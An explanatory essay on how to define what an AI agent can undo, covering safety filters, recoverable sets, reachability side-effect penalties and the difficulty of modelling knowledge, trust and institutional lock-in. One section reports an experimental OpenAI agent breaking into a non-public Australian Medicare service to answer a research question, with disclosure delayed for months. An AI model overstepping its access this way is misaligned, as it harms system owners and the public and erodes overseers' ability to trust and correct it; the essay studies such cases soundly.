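# Recoverability without a given state space: how to define what an AI agent can undo in an open world

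## What do recoverable sets and reachability penalties measure?

Recoverability is an AI agent's ability to bring the world back to an earlier condition, or at least an acceptable one, after it has acted. Control theory and reinforcement learning have each made this idea exact. In control theory, which deals with steering machines such as drones and cars, a recoverable set is a collection of situations from which a controller can still avoid disaster. Reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and reward, uses reachability penalties to lower an agent's reward when the agent cuts off situations it could otherwise have reached.

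Suppose an AI assistant with access to its user's mail sends a client a message containing a confidential figure, such as the lowest price the user's firm would accept. The assistant finds the mistake and uses the mail system's recall function, which removes the message from the client's inbox. The inbox looks as it did before, but the client may already have read the figure, and recalling the message can't make them forget it. A definition of what an agent can undo has to specify whether this counts as undoing the sending.

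The answer matters because an agent can avoid irreversible harm only if it can tell, before acting, which acts are irreversible. If it counts the email as reversible, it will send it without asking, and if it counts every email as irreversible, it will ask so often that its users will probably switch the check off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists sending an email and deleting a file among side effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", and tells the models to take extra care with them. An agent will also meet acts that no list of examples covers, and a definition would have to classify those too.

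### States, actions and policies

Both fields start from the idea of a state, which is a complete description of the situation at one moment. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the control literature, treats a description as complete if its variables are enough to characterise the system and predict its behaviour. The state covers the surroundings as well as the machine. For a car on a race track, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a state of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. The state space is the set of all combinations of values those numbers can take.

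An action is anything the agent can choose at a given moment, such as how hard to brake. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each step and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

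This model is easy to accept for a car on a known track. Two cars with the same five numbers will respond to the same steering in the same way, regardless of how they got there.

### Staying out of failure, or getting back to safety

A designer begins by declaring some states unacceptable. These form the failure set, F, which for a drone might contain every state in which it has hit something. Hsu and colleagues warn that states outside F are not all safe. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to stop or turn is already unsafe, even though it has not yet hit the wall. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule at the time and still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent the failure.

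In its most demanding version, the recoverable set contains every state from which some policy keeps the system out of F forever. Control theorists usually call this the maximal safe set. No computer can check an infinite future step by step, so they look for a controlled-invariant set, which is one where every state has some action that leads to a next state also in the set. A system that starts in such a set can stay in it, and if the set contains no failure state, the system never fails as long as it stays there.

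Wang and colleagues show how to find the largest such set when a model of the motion is available. Take a function l(x) that gives the distance from state x to failure, with negative values inside the failure set. For every policy, find the worst moment on the path that follows, then take the policy whose worst moment is best:

V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the minimum of l along the path.

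A state is recoverable exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and cannot swerve. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. V is therefore +5 at 15 metres from the wall and −2 at 8 metres, although the drone is still flying and undamaged at both distances.

The other version of the recoverable set names the policy in advance. A backup policy is a fixed emergency routine, such as "brake until at rest". The designer also picks a target set, T, of acceptable resting places that contain no failure and that the backup policy never leaves once it is there. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, write the recoverable set over a horizon of H steps as

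C = { x : x₀, …, x_H are all outside F, and x_H is in T },

where x₀ = x and each later state follows from the one before when the backup policy acts. The definition that Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give for continuous time has the same two conditions.

This set is easier to test, since one simulated run shows whether a state belongs to it, but it is usually smaller. The drone at 8 metres might survive by swerving, but it is outside C if its backup policy can only brake. The set also depends on the horizon H. Braking from 10 metres per second takes two seconds, or twenty steps of a tenth of a second. With H = 10, even the drone at 15 metres is outside C, because it is still moving after one second and T contains only states where the drone is at rest.

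Neither version requires a return to the *original* state. The drone may come to rest far from where it started, with its errand abandoned, and still count as recovered, because it only has to meet the designer's definition of acceptable, as set by F and T. In the email example, whoever defines those sets decides whether the client's knowledge matters. If T contains every state in which the message is gone from the inbox, recalling the message counts as a recovery even if the client has already read it.

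Engineers use these sets in safety filters, which check each action an agent proposes and replace it if it would endanger safety. A filter with a backup policy predicts the next state from the present state x and the proposed action u. If that state is in C, the filter allows the action; otherwise it runs the backup policy. Mootz and colleagues prove that, when motion is predictable, the backup policy always works for a system that starts inside C, because the run that put x in C already contains the next H − 1 steps and T guarantees the one after. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to Markov decision processes in which an action can have several outcomes. Its "perfect" filter allows an action if and only if every outcome with positive probability stays in the maximal safe set.

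Most filters interfere more than that. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the excess to the test, because a filter often checks whether the emergency manoeuvre would succeed and may therefore override a plan that was safe without any manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues describe the extreme case of a robot that keeps itself safe by never moving. *Human-AI Safety* proposes applying filters to conversation, and gives the hypothetical example of a filter that amends an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To check the confidential email in the same way, a filter would have to predict the state after sending, simulate "recall and apologise" for H steps, and check whether the result is in T.

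### Reachability and what to compare it with

Where recoverable sets give a yes or no, reachability gives a degree. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), then at DeepMind, wanted a reinforcement learner to avoid needless damage without a designer listing every kind of damage in advance. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

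R(x; y) = the maximum, over policies, of the expected value of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If x and y are the same state, R is 1. If the best policy takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90; at a hundred steps it is about 0.37. If no policy ever gets there, R is 0. Chance counts as well: a route that succeeds half the time, in ten steps, gives about 0.45. With γ set to exactly 1 the time drops out, and R is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The measure has a direction. From an intact vase an agent can easily reach a broken one, and from the broken one it cannot get back.

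The simplest penalty based on this is unreachability, 1 − R(current; baseline), which measures how hard it is to get from the current state back to a baseline state. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, where the designer sets the weight β. With a suitable weight, an agent that has to cross a room goes around the vase because the detour loses little reward, but an agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

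The state of comparison is the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues examined three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did until its last action and then done nothing instead.

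The choice of baseline changed how agents behaved in two small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, two of the measures tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In the other world, a vase moves towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. With the inaction baseline, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoided both faults. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the designer must also simulate what would follow if the agent stayed idle after the action, and what would follow if it had stayed idle instead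 of acting, and compare the two as they unfold.

### The box in the corner

Unreachability also fails to measure the scale of the damage, even with a better baseline. Once the agent has made the baseline unreachable, R is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases brings the same penalty as breaking one. In *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, Krakovna (2018) calls this a "what the hell effect", because after one irreversible act the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid another.

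Relative reachability is the remedy that she and her colleagues proposed. It replaces the single return to the baseline with a survey of every state the agent might want to reach:

penalty = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of states. For each state, take the loss in reachability compared with the baseline, count gains as zero, and average the results.

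The two penalties give different results in the Box environment, a grid of squares from a 2017 suite of safety tests. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can move the box only by pushing. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either route.

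Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ = 1. Nine remain reachable after the push to the right, and four after the push into the corner. The unreachability penalty is 1 for either push, but the relative reachability penalty is 0.1 for the push to the right and 0.6 for the push into the corner.

The experimental results were as expected. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. The researchers trained it for 10,000 episodes under each combination of penalty and baseline, averaged the results over 20 random seeds, and used the best of eight values of β for each penalty. On a scale where 1 is the safe route and 0 is the corner, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, no better than using no penalty. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline. So did attainable utility preservation, which compares how well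 the agent could pursue a set of goals instead of which states it could reach. Tuning β makes the unreachability penalty's failure more convincing, since no weight can separate two routes that receive the same penalty. The result is only slight evidence about agents in general, and the researchers offered it only as a proof of concept in simplistic environments.

Relative reachability is also less sensitive to scale than the example of the hundred vases suggests. If the states differ only in which vases are intact, breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75 and breaking ten raises it to about 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. This happens because the penalty is an average over states. If it were an average over vases, each broken vase would add the same amount.

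### Where the state space enters

The recoverable set depends on the state space first through F and T, which are subsets of that space. A designer can forbid only what the state variables can express. For the race car, Wang and colleagues need only the track's edges and limits on speed and turn rate. To forbid "the client knows our lowest price", a designer would need a variable for what the client knows.

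All the formulas use a transition model, the rule or probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The backup run is a chain of predictions. Computing reachability requires a sum over all possible next states at each step. The two inaction baselines require simulating what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and for this Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of the grid. An uninformative model is not enough. Hsu and colleagues point out that one can always write down an "agnostic" model, in which any state may follow any other, but then any action may lead to failure, and a filter that must guard against every possibility has no recoverable states.

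Reachability also relies on a test of when two states are the same. The calculation of R(x; y) stops with the value 1 when the current state is y, and the choice of state variables determines when that happens. In the Box experiment, the push to the right counted as irreversible because the state included the agent's position as well as the box's. If the test had compared only the box's position, the agent could have restored the baseline after that push but not after the push into the corner, and plain unreachability with γ = 1 would have distinguished the two routes. Similarly, recalling the email is a full return if the state lists only the contents of mailboxes, but may be no return at all if it also lists what people know. Recoverable sets use a looser test, because the system only has to reach some state in T.

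Only relative reachability averages over all states, and this average requires the most information about the state space. It needs a complete list of states, a count of them, and a weight for each; the formula weights them all equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people value access to some states far more than to others, and suggested weights that an agent might learn from human feedback. They also said that the exact measure is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, and proposed averaging over a set of representative states instead. Krakovna's own account adds that an agent does not know all the states when its training begins. In the experiments, the agent built its table of reachability from the states and transitions it had met. It marked every pair of different states as unreachable until it found a path between them. Thousands of episodes are enough to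 fill in such a table on a small grid.

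## Why is there no ready-made state for informational, social and institutional effects?

Five numbers are enough to describe a race car because engineers know from long experience which facts about a car affect where it goes next. Nobody has a comparable list for a client who has read a confidential price, a public that has learned of a break-in, or an industry that is settling on a standard. Putting everything into the state and writing down only the few variables that matter both fail, for opposite reasons.

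### Everything, or a short list

The complete physical state of the world covers every particle, including those in the client's brain, so it includes the client's knowledge of the price. But in practice such a state never returns. Even a much simpler system takes too long. Suppose a hundred coins lie on a table and someone turns over one coin, chosen at random, every second. The coins have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, all equally likely in the long run, so the average wait before the starting arrangement returns is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, and a room full of air has vastly more arrangements than a hundred coins.

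If recovery means restoring the exact state of the world, the reachability of any earlier state is practically zero, whatever the agent did. Changing the baseline helps very little. An inaction baseline cancels the changes that would have happened anyway, but sending one email still warms a processor and leaves entries in a log, and no policy will put every molecule back where it would otherwise have been. Recalling an email, wiping a backup and switching on a lamp therefore all count as practically irreversible. Including the full history of the world in the state has the same problem, because the history only gets longer and so never returns to an earlier state.

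So someone has to decide what to leave out. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which builds a theory of rational choice on states that describe every *relevant* aspect of the world. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states are enough, "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten", and the consequences include a six-egg omelette and five spoiled eggs.

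Savage called such a cut-down model a small world and recognized that its consequences are not final. "A six-egg omelette", for example, covers many possible evenings. A full treatment would replace each consequence with a further decision problem, and so on, until the cook had a plan for the rest of her life. Savage thought this ridiculous as advice, because nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People have to work with small worlds, but he could give no general rule for choosing one and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience. He also showed that a small world can satisfy every axiom of his theory and still yield different probabilities from the larger world it came from.

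That last result matters most for recoverability. If the small world for the confidential email covers only the client's inbox, the recall function passes every test, and nothing in the model shows that the client's knowledge is missing. A designer who already suspects that this knowledge matters can add it, but a fixed list of variables doesn't protect against the ones nobody has thought of.

### Possibilities that nobody can list beforehand

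Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that, at least in biological evolution, more imagination and effort would not supply the missing state space. They point out that physicists fix the phase space (their term for the state space) before asking how anything moves. The founders of thermodynamics, for example, described a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles. The path through such a space may be impossible to predict, as with planets in chaotic orbits, but the space itself stays the same.

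They claim that in evolution the state space changes too. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and we can tell only afterwards which feature of which part had become relevant. The possible uses of a part are indefinite and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them, and nobody can write equations of motion for variables they can't name.

Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps a fish at a steady depth, which he thinks evolved from the lungs of early fish. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) uses the term "adjacent possible" for what is one step away from what exists. Swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once there were fish with lungs, but not before there were multicellular organisms. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) applies the idea to adaptive systems, where each step into the adjacent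 possible changes the state space itself. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) gives the everyday example of an engine block. Nobody can deduce from the fact that it can hold down papers that it can also crack coconuts.

The 2009 paper also concludes that someone who doesn't know the set of possible outcomes can't put a probability measure on it. Relative reachability would run into the same difficulty, because its formula divides by the number of states.

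People who posted holiday photographs in the early 2000s could reasonably have described the effect as "my friends can see these". Face-recognition software later made it possible to use the same pictures to identify strangers. Few people had thought of that variable earlier, and copies of the pictures had already spread by the time many cared about it.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) gives grounds for objecting to the strict claim of impossibility. The paper treats every higher-level description as a partition of the detailed physical states. Such a partition is a state abstraction, because it sorts the states into classes and ignores differences within a class. A finite set of detailed states has finitely many partitions (ten states have 115,975), so a computer could in principle list them all. The list would already include any description that will become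 important in a century, so strict impossibility requires an infinite system. Even in an infinite system, Palessandro notes, most partitions correspond to nothing physically meaningful, and being unable to list them all does not show that nobody can list the useful ones.

Even a complete list of candidate variables may be of no use. Palessandro constructs an infinite system in which every candidate variable is known in advance and whose motion carries out arbitrary computations. Deciding whether a given variable will ever matter in this system is equivalent to deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program.

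If the physical world is finite in the relevant sense, the objection succeeds against the strict claim, but it gives a designer little help. Twenty states have about 52 trillion partitions, and Palessandro concedes that finite systems may be intractable for any computer that anyone could build. The designer also needs a way to tell which partitions matter. To do this, Palessandro fixes a prediction task by choosing something to observe and a number of time steps, then puts two detailed states in the same class if they produce the same sequence of observations.

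For the email, the method gives different answers for different tasks. If the observation is the contents of the inbox over the next hour, a client who has read the price and a client who hasn't belong in the same class. If it is the offers the client makes over the next month, they probably don't. Somebody still has to choose what to observe and for how long, instead of choosing the variables directly.

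### What people know

One candidate for a ready-made state is the possible-worlds model, a standard mathematical model of knowledge that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It represents a person's knowledge as the set of possibilities that the person has not ruled out. The person knows something if it is true in all of them. Suppose the client thinks the firm's lowest price could be 70, 80, 90 or 100 thousand dollars, and the misdirected email gives it as 80. If the client takes the email as certainly true, the client rules out the other three prices.

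In logic, a public announcement is a true statement that everyone concerned hears together. It deletes the possibilities in which the statement is false. If people have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have ruled out, a later announcement can delete more possibilities but can't restore any. So after a follow-up message asking the client to disregard the first one, 80 is still the only possibility left. The client may also learn that the firm regrets having sent the figure.

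Sometimes the leaked fact itself can be changed. When the owner of a leaked password changes it, the thief still knows the old password but must guess the new one from a huge set of possibilities. A leaked diagnosis cannot be replaced in this way, because it is a fact about a person's body and past. The firm's lowest price falls between these cases. The firm can set a new minimum of 85, but the client knows it would have taken 80 last week and will bargain accordingly.

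One breach can expose both kinds of fact. According to a list of Australian breaches in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the telephone company Optus exposed data on 9.5 million customers in 2022, including home addresses, passport numbers and driver's licence numbers. Authorities can issue new numbers, but few people will move house because of a leak. A medical history cannot be replaced at all, and in the same year the health insurer Medibank reported that personal and health-claims data of around 9.7 million current and former customers had been compromised.

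The strict result relies on assumptions that people don't fully meet, because they forget things and doubt what they read. If the client gives the email only a 90 per cent chance of being accurate, later evidence could lower that figure, and a firm willing to deceive could send several more "confidential" prices to confuse the client. So a disclosure isn't quite irreversible, but the ways of reversing it are unreliable or dishonest.

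Adding a second person to the description creates a further difficulty. For one yes-or-no fact and one person there are four states, because the fact is true or false and the person either knows which or doesn't. With two people there are eight. But bargaining also depends on what each side knows about the other's knowledge. If the firm finds out that the client has read its minimum price, it will stop pretending that the minimum is higher. If the client doesn't realise that the firm has found out, the client may misread the change. Adding whether each side knows whether the other knows makes 32 states, and one more level makes 128. Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996) proved in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and the Cardinality of State Spaces* that every combination of answers to such questions is consistent. Each level therefore adds new states, so even one fact and two people give infinitely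 many.

Game theorists have constructed complete spaces of this kind, so even an infinite space can be well defined. But their construction starts from a list of basic facts for people to have beliefs about, and there is no such list here. A designer could also stop at two or three levels of belief, arguing that people rarely reason further. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives a reason for caution. Two players' computers exchange automatic confirmations, any of which may get lost. No finite number of confirmations is enough for perfectly rational players to risk a joint action that they could safely take if the facts were fully common knowledge. Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way, so a cut-off is probably defensible, but it is one more choice the designer has to make.

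### Trust as a record of conduct

Trust is partly a prediction. A client who trusts the firm's assistant expects it to keep the next secret because of how it handled earlier ones. Even after an act is undone, it remains evidence of how the assistant is likely to behave.

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this. It estimates the chance of good conduct next time as (good cases + 1) divided by (all cases + 2). After eighteen kept confidences and no leaks, the client's estimate is 19/20, or 0.95. One leak lowers it to 19/21, about 0.90, and recalling the message changes neither count. The assistant needs nineteen more kept confidences to bring the estimate back to 0.95, and even then the earlier state has not returned. The record is now 37 kept and one leaked, so another leak would lower the estimate only to 0.93 instead of 0.90. Two clients who report the same level of trust can therefore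 react differently to the same event, and a state that listed only the level of trust would not predict their reactions.

Two counts are enough to summarise the past in this toy model only because its rule treats all leaks alike. People distinguish leaks by whether they were careless or deliberate, whether the firm owned up, and how long it took to do so. Later news can also change the meaning of old events. A client who learns that the firm hid a leak two years ago may reinterpret everything it has said since. A summary of the history is safe only if it keeps whatever a later inference might need, and nobody can be sure beforehand what that is.

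A documented case from New Zealand shows that fixing a flaw may not restore trust. Hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents in the patient portal Manage My Health in December 2025. A related flaw, which had let some hospital information into accounts that patients never activated, was fixed in January 2026. Later that year, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Manage My Health breach* (2026) that Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster said the breach had significantly damaged trust in health portals. He also found that many patients had not known they had an account, so they learned this from the breach as well as learning that the portal's security was weak. His assessment of trust is a judgement, not a measurement, and it doesn't establish how long the damage will last. Still, it shows why "the flaw is fixed" is a poor description of the situation, since it leaves out the damage to trust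 and what patients learned.

### Standards and precedents

Institutional effects can become hard to reverse without anyone learning a secret or losing trust. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard economic model of this. People arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

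Suppose half the arrivals value A at 10 and B at 8, the other half have the opposite tastes, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Someone who prefers A compares

10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) with 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of B).

Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses B, so its lead only grows and the market is locked in. The same happens with A if A leads by that much. Until one side leads by 21, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower B's lead by one, so the probability that B wins is (B's lead + 21)/42. This probability starts at one half, and each adoption of B raises it by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points.

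This makes it hard to say which act was irreversible. A yes-or-no test would pick out the adoption that raised B's lead from 20 to 21. But in terms of reachability, that adoption reduced A's chance by the same 2.4 points as every adoption before it.

Suppose an AI coding assistant sets up ten projects with software library B when B already leads A by 15. The lead rises to 25, and A's chance of winning drops from about 14 per cent to zero. If the assistant deletes the ten projects straight away, the lead returns to 15 and A can win again. If forty other people choose a library before it deletes them, all forty choose B and the lead grows to 65. Deleting the ten projects then reduces the lead only to 55, so the lock-in remains even though the assistant has undone everything it did.

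Economists disagree about how often markets lock in to an inferior product. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was only weak evidence for a better layout than the QWERTY keyboard, the most famous example. They also stressed that people who would profit from a switch have a reason to organise one. Their criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of Arthur's model, but his assumption that nobody ever switches looks too strong.

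Legal precedent differs from a market in that someone usually has the authority to reverse it. In common-law countries, a ruling binds lower courts in later cases of the same kind. Suppose a company's AI legal assistant files an appeal by mistake and the company loses. The company can compensate its opponent and settle, but the ruling still applies to everyone else. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), the US Supreme Court decided that a settlement does not normally justify setting aside the judgment under review. A higher court could overrule the company's precedent, or a legislature could change the law.

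An institution's power to reverse its decisions can change even when the decisions themselves do not. From 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it could not depart from its own decisions, so only Parliament could undo them. In 1966 the court announced that it could now depart from them.

### Whose actions count?

The reachability formula takes the best result over all policies, which in Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds were the policies of a single agent. When other people can also act, recoverability can mean at least two things. Agent-alone recoverability is what the agent could restore by its own actions, with everyone else behaving as they are likely to. Joint recoverability is what a named group could restore if its members coordinated. Adding members to the group can't lower joint recoverability, because the new members could always do what they would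 have done anyway.

In the software library example, suppose users can switch, which Arthur's model doesn't allow, and B leads A by 55 users. A user who prefers A and switches to it alone loses about 3.4 in benefits. If 18 users switch together, B's lead falls to 19, and newcomers who prefer A start choosing it again. A modest group of users could therefore produce this change, but the assistant can't do so by deleting its own work.

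Neither what the agent can undo alone nor what all of humanity can undo together is a good guide by itself. If the agent must be able to restore everything alone, then giving someone a password that only an administrator can change counts as irreversible, even if the administrator could change it in a minute. If all of humanity can help, almost every standard, law and ruling counts as recoverable, because people made them and could agree to unmake them. The agent could then count on cooperation that it has no reason to expect. A usable definition would have to say who may help and how likely they are to do it. Some effects are irreversible under either definition, such as a client remembering an old price.

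### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had informational, social and institutional effects on a government website in Australia. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, which was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the research questions it was given was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service offered aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, and searched technical information and source code there for the answer.

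Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed the government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later.

The server could largely be repaired. Somebody could delete the files the agent had written and close the security hole it had used. The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers, and moved the data to more secure systems, according to the Associated Press report in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). That counts as recovery in the control theorist's sense, even though the portal is closed.

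The effects on what people knew were more mixed. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among what the model retrieved. If the later account is right, replacing the credentials makes the agent's knowledge of them useless, as with the leaked password. The non-public statistics needed a different remedy. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as not particularly sensitive and said it had since been made public. OpenAI still had the information, but publication made it available to everyone else, so the difference stopped mattering. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If it had, neither replacement nor publication would have worked, just as neither would for the Medibank customers.

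Replacing credentials also requires someone to know that they have leaked. The agent could perhaps have deleted its own test file, but only the service's owner had the authority to change credentials and repair the server. OpenAI did not tell the owner that anything needed repair until the email, 83 days after the break-in. Joint recoverability was high in principle throughout, but little of it was usable until then. An agent that leaves an act unreported can turn a reversible effect into a lasting one, especially if someone else exploits the weakness in the meantime.

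The delay also did damage. Albanese complained about the access itself, how long OpenAI had taken to give notice and how it had done so. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised steps to rebuild trust. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Cleaning up the server in June would not have stopped Australians from drawing the conclusion they drew from the silence in August. It is unclear how much trust was lost. The Straits Times quotes a survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, but pollsters conducted it in August, before the public knew.

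The institutional effects are still unfolding. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. The government will also set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and Information Age expects dedicated legislation in 2027. A later government or parliament could reverse these changes, but OpenAI could not. Few people may want them reversed, but recoverability measures only whether they can be, not whether they should be.

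It is also hard to say how much of this the agent caused. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight earlier in 2026, before anyone in his government knew of the breach, and Information Age reports that the incident added impetus to existing plans for legislation. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. An inaction baseline would require estimating what rules Australia would have adopted if the agent had given up on its question about skin medicines, and nobody has a model that can do that.

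## How much does the verdict change when the same act is described differently?

Nobody has a model of how Australia makes its laws, but a model of the confidential email can be small enough to work out by hand. It needs three states:

- A: the message is unsent.
- B: the message is in the client's inbox and the client has read it.
- C: the assistant has recalled the message, but the client still knows the price.

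Sending the message moves the world from A to B, and recalling it moves the world from B to C. From C, the assistant can send the same message again, which returns the world to B. No action leads back to A. Every action works with certainty and γ is 1, so a state's reachability is 1 if any route leads to it and 0 otherwise. The baseline is doing nothing, which leaves the world in A.

The assistant can reach all three states from A, but only B and C from B. Sending the message makes one of the three states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/3. Recalling the message doesn't lower the penalty, because A is also unreachable from C.

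The penalty changes if the designer keeps the act, the client and the price the same and alters only the list of states:

| Description | Number of states | States lost by sending | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | A | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Mailbox contents only | 2 | none | 0 |
| C split into ten variants | 12 | A | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 |
| A split into ten variants | 12 | all ten variants of A | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |

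If the description covers only the mailbox, A and C are the same state, "no message in the inbox", and the assistant can return to it by recalling the message. The ten variants of C could differ in which of ten stock apologies the assistant attached to the recall. It can get from any of these variants to any other by resending and recalling, so sending still loses only A, but the formula now divides by 12. The ten variants of A could be ten folders that might hold the unsent draft. The assistant can move the draft between folders until it sends it, after which it can't return to any of the ten states.

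With a variants of A, b of B and c of C, the penalty is a/(a + b + c). A designer can get any fraction between 0 and 1 this way, and the choice can change what the agent does. Suppose sending earns a reward of 1 and the assistant incurs the penalty once, multiplied by a weight β of 4. The weighted penalty for sending is 1.33 with the original three states, 0 with the mailbox alone, 0.33 with ten apologies and 3.33 with ten folders. The assistant sends the email only in the two cases where the weighted penalty is below 1.

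The example is constructed, and a sensible designer wouldn't count apologies. It shows that the formula allows this error, but not how often a real system would make it. Some added details are harmless. Adding a lamp that the assistant can always switch on and off turns three states into six. Sending the message loses two of the six, so the penalty is still 1/3. The average changes only when a detail splits some states more than others. Such details are common. For example, once the client knows the price, a description can include whom the client told and whether those people believed it, neither of which applies while the message is unsent.

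### Tests that give a yes or no

A definition that doesn't use an average still depends on the description. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) includes this dependence in its definition. STRIPS is a language for AI planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and it describes a state by the facts that are true in it. An action is uniformly reversible with respect to a set of states S if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it, whichever state in S the agent started from.

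The verdict can change with the set of starting states, S, even when the vocabulary stays the same. Suppose the vocabulary contains two facts, "the message is in the inbox" and "the client knows the price". If S contains only the state in which the inbox is empty and the client already knows the price, recalling the message completely undoes sending it. If S also contains the state in which the inbox is empty and the client doesn't know the price, no sequence of actions undoes sending it.

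*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines reversibility for actions with several possible outcomes. A policy weakly reverts an action if, after every outcome, it might end in the original state. It strongly reverts the action if, after every outcome, it can end only in the original state and can still reach that state from every state it might enter. Suppose the client hasn't opened the email yet, so a recall may arrive before or after the client reads it. Sending is weakly but not strongly reversible if the state includes what the client knows, but strongly reversible if the state includes only the mailbox, because the inbox ends up empty either way.

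### One state, or a state for every history

At one extreme, a designer could treat every situation as the same state. The agent could then never leave that state, so its reachability would always be 1 and every penalty would be 0, even for leaking all the firm's files.

At the other extreme, the state is the full history of the agent's actions. If the world is deterministic, those actions determine everything else, and if each run lasts a fixed number of steps, the number of histories is finite. Under these two assumptions, every action except doing nothing gets the same penalty.

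If an agent with history h takes action a, its history becomes "h, then a", while the baseline is "h, then nothing". Histories only grow, so every history reachable from the first has a in that position, and every history reachable from the second has "nothing" there. No history is therefore reachable from both, and the agent has lost everything it could have reached from the baseline. The size of this loss depends only on the baseline, so it is the same for every a.

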